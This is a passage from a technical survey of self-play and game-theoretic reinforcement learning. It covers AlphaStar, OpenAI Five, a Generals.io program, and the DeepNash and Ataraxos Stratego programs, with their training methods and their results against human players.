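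In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, the Ancient. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march toward both bases, and heroes earn gold by killing them. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its program makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At a typical moment, the program chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

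StarCraft II and Dota 2 are zero-sum contests between two sides, so equilibrium play would be as safe in them as it is in two-player poker. Poker programs find equilibrium play by tracking every hand an opponent could hold, but a StarCraft player could be hiding too many different armies to list. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five therefore do no search during play. Each is a neural network that takes in what the player has observed and gives a probability for every possible next action.

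Both networks learned by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. Against a fixed opponent, this amounts to looking for a best response, so what the network learns depends heavily on its training opponents.

### Fictitious play and response oracles

Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, keeps self-play from cycling by choosing the best reply to the average of all past choices. For example, a learner playing rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, starts with rock and then keeps choosing the best reply to its own past choices. When two replies are equally good, it switches to the new one.

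It picks rock once, then paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. The record holds four rocks, five papers and three scissors, and the best reply to that mixture earns 1/12 of a point per game. After n picks, the best reply earns 1/n, so the record approaches the equilibrium.

With neural networks, the learner saves copies of itself during training and draws its opponents from them at random. Vinyals and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The learner wastes many games on old copies that it already beats almost every time. And if one copy has found a weakness in the learner, the learner plays that copy so rarely that it can ignore the weakness.

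Double oracle, a method from 2003, picks opponents more selectively. It keeps a short list of strategies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the small game restricted to those strategies. It then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy and adds that response to the player's list. Once neither response does better than the strategies already listed, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the best response.

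Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to games too large for exact best responses. In their method, policy-space response oracles, the list contains neural networks. Each round has three steps:

1. Play the listed policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each policy a probability.
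3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the list.

Lanctot and colleagues start the list with a policy that acts at random. In rock-paper-scissors that is already the equilibrium, so a list that starts with rock is more instructive. The best response to rock is paper. The second round then begins with this table, which shows the points earned by the policy on the left:

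| | Against rock | Against paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 |

Paper does better than rock against either opponent, so the equilibrium of this small game is to play paper every time. The new policy trains against paper and learns scissors, which always wins. In the third round, the table covers all of rock-paper-scissors, and its equilibrium plays each choice with probability one third. No response earns more than zero on average against that mixture, so the method stops.

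Naive self-play would train against scissors alone in the third round and return to rock.

Changing how the second step assigns probabilities turns the method into an older one. It becomes naive self-play if the latest policy gets all the probability, fictitious play if every policy gets an equal share, and double oracle if the probabilities come from the equilibrium of the table.

Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case for this method, because its equilibrium uses every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games an equilibrium needs far fewer strategies than the game contains. The method still takes a lot of computation, because each new network may have to relearn the basics of the game and the table grows quickly, with K^n entries for K policies for each of n players. Responding only to the equilibrium can also leave a policy unprepared for situations that equilibrium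 play never reaches, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy on the list at least a small probability. Researchers were still trying to reduce the computation in 2026, when *Simulation-Free PSRO* proposed a version without game simulation. *Code-Space Response Oracles*, published the same year, used language models to generate policies that people can interpret.

### How AlphaStar learned

Playing good opponents does not help a learner that never comes across a good strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning discourages building them. To discover that aircraft are worth building, the program would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly by chance.

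DeepMind therefore started with imitation. Its networks, one for each race, learned to predict actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained on 16,000 games won by very strong players. With this training alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the networks for winning and penalized them when their action probabilities differed from the imitation network's. In some games, AlphaStar also earned a bonus for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game. A second part of the network estimated the chance of winning, and during training it also received the opponent's observations. In a test, the average win rate was 82% with those observations and 22% without them. AlphaStar used this estimate only in training, so it did not see its opponents' observations in its matches.

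To supply opponents, DeepMind introduced league training, in which 12 agents of three types trained at once and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a shared pool.

- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against the pool. The remaining 15% were against former main agents that they could no longer beat and earlier exploiters that had found weaknesses in them.
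- Three main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole pool, to find strategies that nobody in it could beat.

Training reset main exploiters to the imitation network each time a copy of them was added to the pool, and reset league exploiters a quarter of the time. The resets let them specialize in one trick without having to play well in general. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares them to a friend who practices one strategy to expose a player's flaws.

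The main agents met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. If an agent beats a saved opponent with probability x, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the pool contains three opponents, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Fictitious play would give each a third.

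DeepMind trained the league for 44 days, using 32 of Google's AI chips for each agent, and by the end it had almost 900 players. To see which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with Protoss on both sides. In the table, each version after the second adds one component to the version above it. A higher rating means a stronger player. A program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's own "elite" computer opponent is rated 603.

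| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for straying from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| With openings from human games | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

Human data made much more difference to AlphaStar than the league did. Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than the game's "very easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Adding exploiters to the league raised the rating of an already strong program by 284 points.

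Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents without exploiters. Pure self-play reached a higher rating than fictitious play, 1,519 against 1,143, but it forgot more, winning an average of 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with 69% for fictitious play. Mixing self-play with the preference for hard opponents did best on both measures, with a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%.

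### The exhibition matches and the ladder

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, using an earlier version of the program and the league. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* reported that it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map. Komincz was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but Wünsch normally played Zerg. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* reported that the wins shown on the launch broadcast were recordings. In the one live game, Komincz beat a version that had trained for only seven days.

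In its ten wins, AlphaStar received information about every visible unit on the map at once. The version that lost the live match had to move a camera to see each area, as human players do.

Many StarCraft players also complained that AlphaStar's clicking was superhuman. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. Five days later, DeepMind added to the post that Wünsch's figure was high partly because he used key settings that repeat commands rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AlphaStar's lower average therefore did not rule out superhuman speed in the few seconds that decide a battle. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions, but the matches could not separate the effect of AlphaStar's decisions from that of its speed and precision.

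DeepMind tightened the limits for the next test. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond, and it decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to surprises. Wünsch, by then a member of the team, approved the limits and said that the program's control no longer felt superhuman. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, slightly more than human players' 165, but its peak was 587, compared with 1,814 for humans. Doubling the action limit lowered the program's rating in one experiment, possibly because it then spent its training on fine control of units instead of strategy.

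AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, as all three races.

| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

On average, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, or all but about 180 of them. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with every race. Wünsch, a professional, was rated about 6,336 at the time, so AlphaStar was close to professional level but not above the best players.

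Thirty games per race are also weak evidence of how the program would fare against opponents who had time to study it, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge they did not directly test. Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a simpler mix of opponents and relied on large-scale training. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. In training, the current version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The program started without human data, but besides the reward for winning, it received hand-designed rewards and penalties for events such as collecting resources or losing a hero.

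It learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update from changing the policy too much. Let A be an action's advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected, and let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a successful action earns no further credit once its probability is 20% higher than before.

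Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, or 250 years per day. The game and the program's code kept changing, so the researchers developed methods, which they called surgery, to carry a trained network over to a new version, and used them more than 20 times. To check how surgery had affected the result, they later trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing power of the original training, and the new network beat the old one in more than 98% of games. The program that played the world champions was therefore far from the best the method could produce.

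OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI banned items that let a player control several units at once, and scripts chose which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

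OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. After eight times as much total training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people. It also received all the visible information at every step without clicking around the map.

### What the Arena winners found

Two games are too few to show whether a program has weaknesses, so OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues report that the program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. But human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, many probably because they were losing and some for technical reasons. Excluding the abandoned games, the program won 99.0%.

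According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win against OpenAI Five came after 459 games. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team beat OpenAI Five. Its players avoided group fights and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map, a tactic known as split-pushing. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps reached their base, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five did not respond well to invisibility and was slow to defend its Ancient.

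A likely explanation is that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights and trained only against versions of itself that did the same, so it may have seldom met a team that refused to fight. AlphaStar's main exploiters were meant to find weaknesses like this during training. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also blamed some losses on the scripted parts, which more training could not improve. He expected the program to be able to learn how to handle invisibility.

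Brockman also argued that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The figures partly support this, since 99% of teams never won a game. But one team won ten, so the program had a weakness that well-prepared players could exploit repeatedly.

The Arena also let people play alongside copies of the program. The program had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it worked well enough with people that OpenAI's testers reported feeling supported by it. Cooperation is easier in Dota 2 than in games where allies may turn on each other, because teammates win or lose together.

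### Generals.io: superhuman play without a league

The 2019 systems did not show whether such elaborate training was necessary. Researchers could test this with limited resources in Generals.io, an online strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program only against its current self and rewarded it only for winning.

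In the two-player version, each player has a general on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and tries to capture the other's. Territory produces soldiers, and players see only their own cells and those next to them. Every half second, each player sends soldiers from one cell to a neighboring one, with both moves happening simultaneously. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army, so a sudden change in the opponent's totals is a clue to what is happening out of sight.

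| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | Generals.io program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of people | No human data | No human data |
| Reward | Winning, plus bonuses for human openings | Winning, plus hand-designed signals | Winning |
| Training opponents | League of almost 900 players | 80% current version, 20% older versions | Current version |
| Training time | 44 days | 180 days over ten months | 7 days |
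| Hardware | 384 AI chips | Up to 1,536 graphics processors for the learning step alone | 4 graphics processors |

An untrained program that moves at random almost never captures a general 17 steps away, so it would have almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started the two generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance in stages as the program learned to beat a random player. They also rewarded it for keeping its choices somewhat random, which prevented it from settling on a narrow strategy too early. Dropping the least informative training data halved the computation needed for each training round.

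The version that played against people averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. It was stronger than the latest network in every test after the first few thousand rounds, by 65 rating points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average keeps some skill against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Fictitious play and CFR average strategies instead, which has theoretical guarantees that averaging a network's parameters lacks.

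The network also seems to have learned to estimate where the hidden general is. One of its 56 attention heads, which determine the parts of the input the network focuses on, usually pointed near the opponent's general. After the two sides had met but before the program had found it, the head pointed to the correct three-by-three block of cells or a neighboring one on 79% of turns. A random guess would do so 12% of the time. Straka and colleagues did not test whether the program's decisions depend on this head.

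The program played on the public ladder for two months in 2026 and led all ten weekly standings that overlapped with this period. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, including about 70% of those against people rated 100 or higher. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, 32–18. Fifteen of the games against these two players took place after the two months. The program ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. It did not change during this time, so Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness and still lost about three quarters of them. This is better evidence against an easy exploit than AlphaStar's 30 games per race, although an opponent trained specifically to beat the program could still find one.

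### What this means for StarCraft

The Generals.io result shows that hidden information and simultaneous moves do not in themselves make a league necessary. Work on Stratego and a large comparison of learning algorithms also found that simpler self-play can be enough. But Straka and colleagues did not train a league on Generals.io for comparison, so a league might still have produced a stronger program or reached the same strength sooner.

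More computing power can make up for the lack of some aids, such as imitation and extra rewards. An earlier Generals.io program, by two of the same researchers, used both, along with three networks that trained against one another, and reached the top 25 on the ladder. The newer program beat it 22–1. In a separate test, extra rewards gave a lead of about 150 rating points after 24 hours of training, but only about 90 after 48 hours.

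StarCraft is much harder to explore than Generals.io. A Generals.io player has at most 4,761 options on the largest board and doesn't choose among types of unit, while a StarCraft player has about 10^26 options at each step. Placing the generals closer together gives a beginner its first wins in Generals.io, but a similar change would not teach a StarCraft player to build the right army. In AlphaStar's experiments, the program trained without human data hardly learned to play. Self-play from scratch might still work in StarCraft, since that result came from a short run with 2019 methods, but success in a simpler game doesn't show that it would.

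Simulator speed also matters. The Generals.io simulator advances 42.8 million game turns per second on one graphics processor, while training AlphaStar took 16,000 StarCraft II matches running in parallel for each agent.

AlphaStar, from 2019, remains the usual reference point for StarCraft II. Straka and colleagues cite it as the field's StarCraft result and compare their own program with no newer one. Under the limits that Wünsch approved, AlphaStar's published ratings were those of a very strong player, but below those of the top professionals. The version that beat Komincz 5–0 had looser speed limits and could see more of the map than he could.

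## DeepNash and Ataraxos: from expert to superhuman Stratego

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did no search during play, because an opponent could be hiding too many different things to list. Stratego is a board game with simple rules, but it presents the same obstacle. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two types, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board, or both leave if the ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

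### Why poker methods fail at Stratego

A set includes eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners and a single Marshal, so many orderings of the 40 pieces look alike. The number of different arrangements is

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

Subgame solving in Texas hold'em has to track probabilities for only 1,326 possible hands per player. Stratego has so many possible arrangements that a list with one byte for each would fill about 10^21 terabytes. Battles reveal pieces and shorten the list, but a program has to play the opening before that happens.

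The number of possible games is also enormous. Stratego's game tree has about 10^535 positions, 10^175 times as many as Go's.

### Regularized Nash Dynamics

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it from scratch by self-play, without human games or search.

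DeepNash's training method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, addresses the tendency of self-play to cycle among strategies. Fictitious play and CFR solve this problem by averaging strategies over the whole history of training. This is awkward with neural networks because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their strategies. A program therefore has to store old copies or train another network to imitate them. Regularized Nash Dynamics instead changes the game so that the latest strategies converge.

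In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time, but in ordinary self-play the two probabilities keep circling around 50% without settling there.

Regularized Nash Dynamics starts from a reference strategy for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Alter the rewards so that players pay a penalty for straying from their references.
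2. Train both players in the altered game until their strategies stop changing.
3. Make those strategies the new references.

Suppose the first player takes action a, which her strategy x chooses with probability x(a) and her reference chooses with probability r(a). Her opponent takes action b, with probabilities y(b) and s(b). Her altered reward is

u(a, b) − η × log(x(a) / r(a)) + η × log(y(b) / s(b)),

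where u is the ordinary payoff and η sets the strength of the penalty. She pays for choosing an action more often than her reference does, and she collects whatever her opponent pays, so the game is still zero-sum. The penalty acts as a brake on the circling. Training in the altered game settles where each x(a) is proportional to

r(a) × e^(q(a)/η),

with q(a) standing for the action's average ordinary payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

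The table applies this to matching pennies with η = 0.5 and a first player whose reference initially shows heads 90% of the time. The last column gives the points per game that a best response would win against the more exploitable player.

| Round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting references | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 0.43 |
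| 2 | 43% | 41% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 45% | 51% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 49% | 52% | 0.04 |

The stable point of a single round is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty still pulls each player toward the old reference. Updating the reference removes that pull gradually. If the references are already an equilibrium, the stable point is the same pair of strategies.

In Stratego, DeepNash can only approximate the training step. Its strategies are neural networks that choose both the initial arrangement of pieces and the moves.

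### DeepNash against programs and people

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of the earlier Stratego programs it played. In April 2022 it played people on the online games site Gravon, where it won 42 of the 50 games that counted and reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. DeepMind (2022) presented these results as mastery of the game.

Sokota and colleagues, who later built the stronger program Ataraxos, give several reasons to doubt that these opponents were a test of top-level play. Most players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of programs. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, and so that they could reuse a trick in later games.

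Sokota and colleagues have an interest in playing down an earlier program, but a later event supports their view. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players who played it won, including Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. DeepNash was therefore much better than any earlier program and most people, but not better than the best players.

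### Fading the penalty

Ataraxos came from a small university team led by Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon University and Gabriele Farina of MIT. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos regularizes self-play, but it keeps the reference fixed and gradually weakens the penalty instead of moving the reference.

The idea comes from magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and others published in 2023. Let D(π, ρ) measure how far a strategy π is from another strategy ρ. It is the average of log(π(a) / ρ(a)) over the actions that π chooses, and it is zero when the two are identical. At each step, magnetic mirror descent picks the new strategy π that maximizes

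(average value of π's actions) − α × D(π, ρ) − β × D(π, π_now).

Here ρ is the fixed reference, which the researchers call the magnet, and π_now is the current strategy. The α term regularizes the strategy. The β term limits how far it can change in one step, so a larger β means a smaller step.

The doubled-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, shows why α has to shrink. With a magnet that chooses all three equally often, strategies settle at 42.7% rock, 30.6% paper and 26.7% scissors when α is 1. They settle at 41.3%, 38.6% and 20.1% when α is 0.1, and within a fifth of a percentage point of equilibrium when α is 0.01. But a weaker penalty does less to damp the cycles, so large steps can start them again. Taking small steps from the start would avoid that, but learning would be very slow.

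Ataraxos therefore starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduces both over time. For the network that chooses moves, α fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds of training, and the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, fell by a factor of 20. The magnet picks one of the movable pieces at random and then one of that piece's legal moves. The updates use the same clipping as PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, in addition to the two penalties.

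When Sokota and colleagues weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play then became too predictable, learning stalled, and the final program was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, the program stayed weak.

A separate network learns to set up the 40 pieces, placing them one square at a time. It learns only from whether games are won or lost, while the network that chooses moves also learns from estimates made during a game. The move network trains only on the quarter of moves that turned out most unexpectedly good or bad. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and also made the program stronger, though the researchers have not explained why it did.

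### Searching without a complete list

DeepNash's creators had avoided search because they thought it could not scale to Stratego. Ataraxos does search, but it samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces instead of listing them all. A belief network learns to predict these pieces from what a player has seen, using self-play games in which the true arrangement is available. The network predicts one piece at a time based on its earlier predictions, so it won't place a second Marshal after placing the first.

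Before each move, the program goes through the following procedure:

1. It uses the belief network to sample possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. It tries every legal move in each sampled arrangement and lets the moves network play both sides, 40 moves deep, for about 1,000 playouts in total.
3. It estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing at the end of each playout and averages them to get a value q(a) for each move a.
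4. It takes one step of magnetic mirror descent for the current decision only and draws its move from the result.

In the last step, the probability of each move is proportional to

[e^(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)),

where π is the moves network's own strategy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, and the magnet rates them equally. If the search finds that B is worth 0.02 more, the same as one extra percentage point of winning instead of losing, the new probabilities are 37% for A and 63% for B.

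The program can safely take a larger step here than in training because the step changes its play in only one position, while a training update changes the network's play in every position, and because 1,000 playouts give a more accurate value than a training game does.

The belief network and the playouts both assume that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. DeepStack and Libratus guarded against such assumptions being wrong by offering the opponent an alternative payoff. Ataraxos instead relies on the β term, which keeps its choice close to what the network learned in self-play. The table shows how much this matters. Ratings use the Elo scale, where a 123-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 67%.

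| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Moves network without search | 2,095 |
| Search as used in the match | 2,218 |
| Shallower search, 10 moves deep with 200 playouts | 2,169 |
| Search with guesses that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1,733 |

Without that penalty, search made the program far weaker than it was without search, because it learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. Search helped even with crude guesses about the hidden pieces, though learned guesses worked better. Because the search imitates only one learning step, extra computing time can improve it only up to a point.

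### The series against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships, which ties the record, and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Over three weeks, he played 20 games against Ataraxos on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If the games had been independent and the sides equally strong, it would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could test an idea in one game and reuse it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, called this a large handicap for the program. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has replays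 of all 20 games.

The series tested Ataraxos against only one player's ideas. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against attendees, winning 38 and losing 2. These opponents brought a wider range of playing styles, though they can't all have been as strong as Niemeijer.

Players noticed that Ataraxos often put valuable pieces near the front and its Flag in a back corner, a position that people find hard to defend. It moved its pieces in ways that made them hard to identify, and it used some bluffs that people consider too risky. It was also more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening when pressing on would have been unfavorable, as it did in the eleventh game against Niemeijer.

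Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, based partly on what one of its creators recalled.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | Replaced repeatedly | Fixed, with a fading penalty |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
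| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips | 16 Nvidia H100 processors for play, 4 for the belief network |
| Training time | 2–3 months | 1 week for play, 4 days for the belief network |

Part of the saving comes from a custom simulator that runs on graphics processors, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so it learned more from each one.

DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other. Sokota's team asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Results against older programs don't show which is stronger, because Ataraxos also won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of the five it played. The best indirect evidence is that Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash in 2023, won only 1 of 20 games against Ataraxos.

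The researchers first posted their paper in November 2025 and later retitled it. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the final version appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026.

### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota's team applied the same design to three other games, training new networks for each. Barrage Stratego is a faster variant with only eight pieces per side, in which luck and bluffing count for more. Ataraxos played three two-time Barrage world champions. The belief network was not ready when the matches began, so the program played at first without search.

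| Opponent | World ranking | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer was close enough that luck could explain the result, but luck does not explain the results of all four series together. By the second series, Niemeijer had had 50 games to study the program's starting arrangements, which were the same with and without search, and he still did worse than in the first.

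Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Ataraxos set new records with two, three, four and five players. The table shows the share of games in which it reached 25 points.

| Players | No player searches | Every player searches |
|---|---|---|
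| 2 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 27% | 58% |

The average score rose with each additional player that used search. But all the players were copies of the same program, and playing Hanabi with strangers is harder.

Dou dizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two cooperating peasants. With search, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.199 points per deal (standard error 0.015). The programs played each of 10,000 deals twice, switching sides, so neither could benefit from better cards. Without search, Ataraxos still won by 0.152 points per deal. The researchers did not test Ataraxos against people, so the result shows only that it is the best published dou dizhu program.

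Together, the games show that the method also works when some or all of the players cooperate. They don't test whether it works when allies can turn on each other, because any two players are either fully on the same side or fully opposed.

### Are the game-theoretic methods necessary?

Ataraxos learned with fairly ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a strong penalty that weakened on the right schedule. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* explains that researchers had long assumed game-theoretic algorithms would clearly do better in games of imperfect information than general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

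Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They argued that the earlier evidence was poor. Many papers compared methods on tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, where success depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. Others played programs against each other in large games, where A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers who expected PPO to fail may also have put little effort into tuning it, and it seems to need more randomness in its play than it does in ordinary single-player tasks.

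The team wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly for five games with millions of information sets. One was Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn in two of these versions and can try again in the other two.

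They compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs, covering 350 combinations of settings and using over 345,000 hours of processor time.

| Type | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Based on fictitious play | NFSP |
| Based on double oracle | PSRO, the response-oracle method of Lanctot and colleagues |
| Based on CFR | ESCHER |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash |
| Generic policy gradient | PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent |

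None of the first four algorithms outperformed the generic methods. One likely reason is that fictitious play and double oracle must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for each best response. Adapting CFR to neural networks can require dividing by the probability of reaching a situation, which makes the training signal very noisy when that probability is small.

Rudolph and colleagues also explain why PPO can work even though naive self-play goes in cycles. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO seeks higher payoffs, rewards some randomness and limits the size of each update. With enough randomness, it is close to a regularized method. This explanation fits the Generals.io result, in which Straka and colleagues used plain policy-gradient self-play with a reward for randomness.

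Four of the paper's authors also worked on Ataraxos, and Sokota helped invent magnetic mirror descent, so the team was not neutral. But they published their code and all the runs, so other researchers can check whether the rival methods were tested fairly. The study's design also limits the result. Exact calculation is possible only in games far smaller than Stratego, and the comparison covers only methods that learn without modeling the game, so it gives no reason to replace CFR in programs that search during play, such as Libratus.

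*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games of imperfect information. The method uses ordinary action values instead of CFR's counterfactual ones. The proof applies to the best strategy that appears during training, which may not be the last. A regularized equilibrium also differs from a true one by an amount that depends on the regularization penalty.

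## Programs for fog-of-war chess, mahjong and bridge

Players see every move in Stratego and every bet in poker, but in fog-of-war chess they often don't see each other's moves. Mahjong has four players and involves a lot of luck. Bridge partners may tell each other about their cards only through legal bids and plays.

### Obscuro: search without common knowledge

Fog-of-war chess uses the pieces and moves of ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, and the opponent may not have seen the attack coming. Zhang and Sandholm built Obscuro, the first program to beat the game's top-ranked player.

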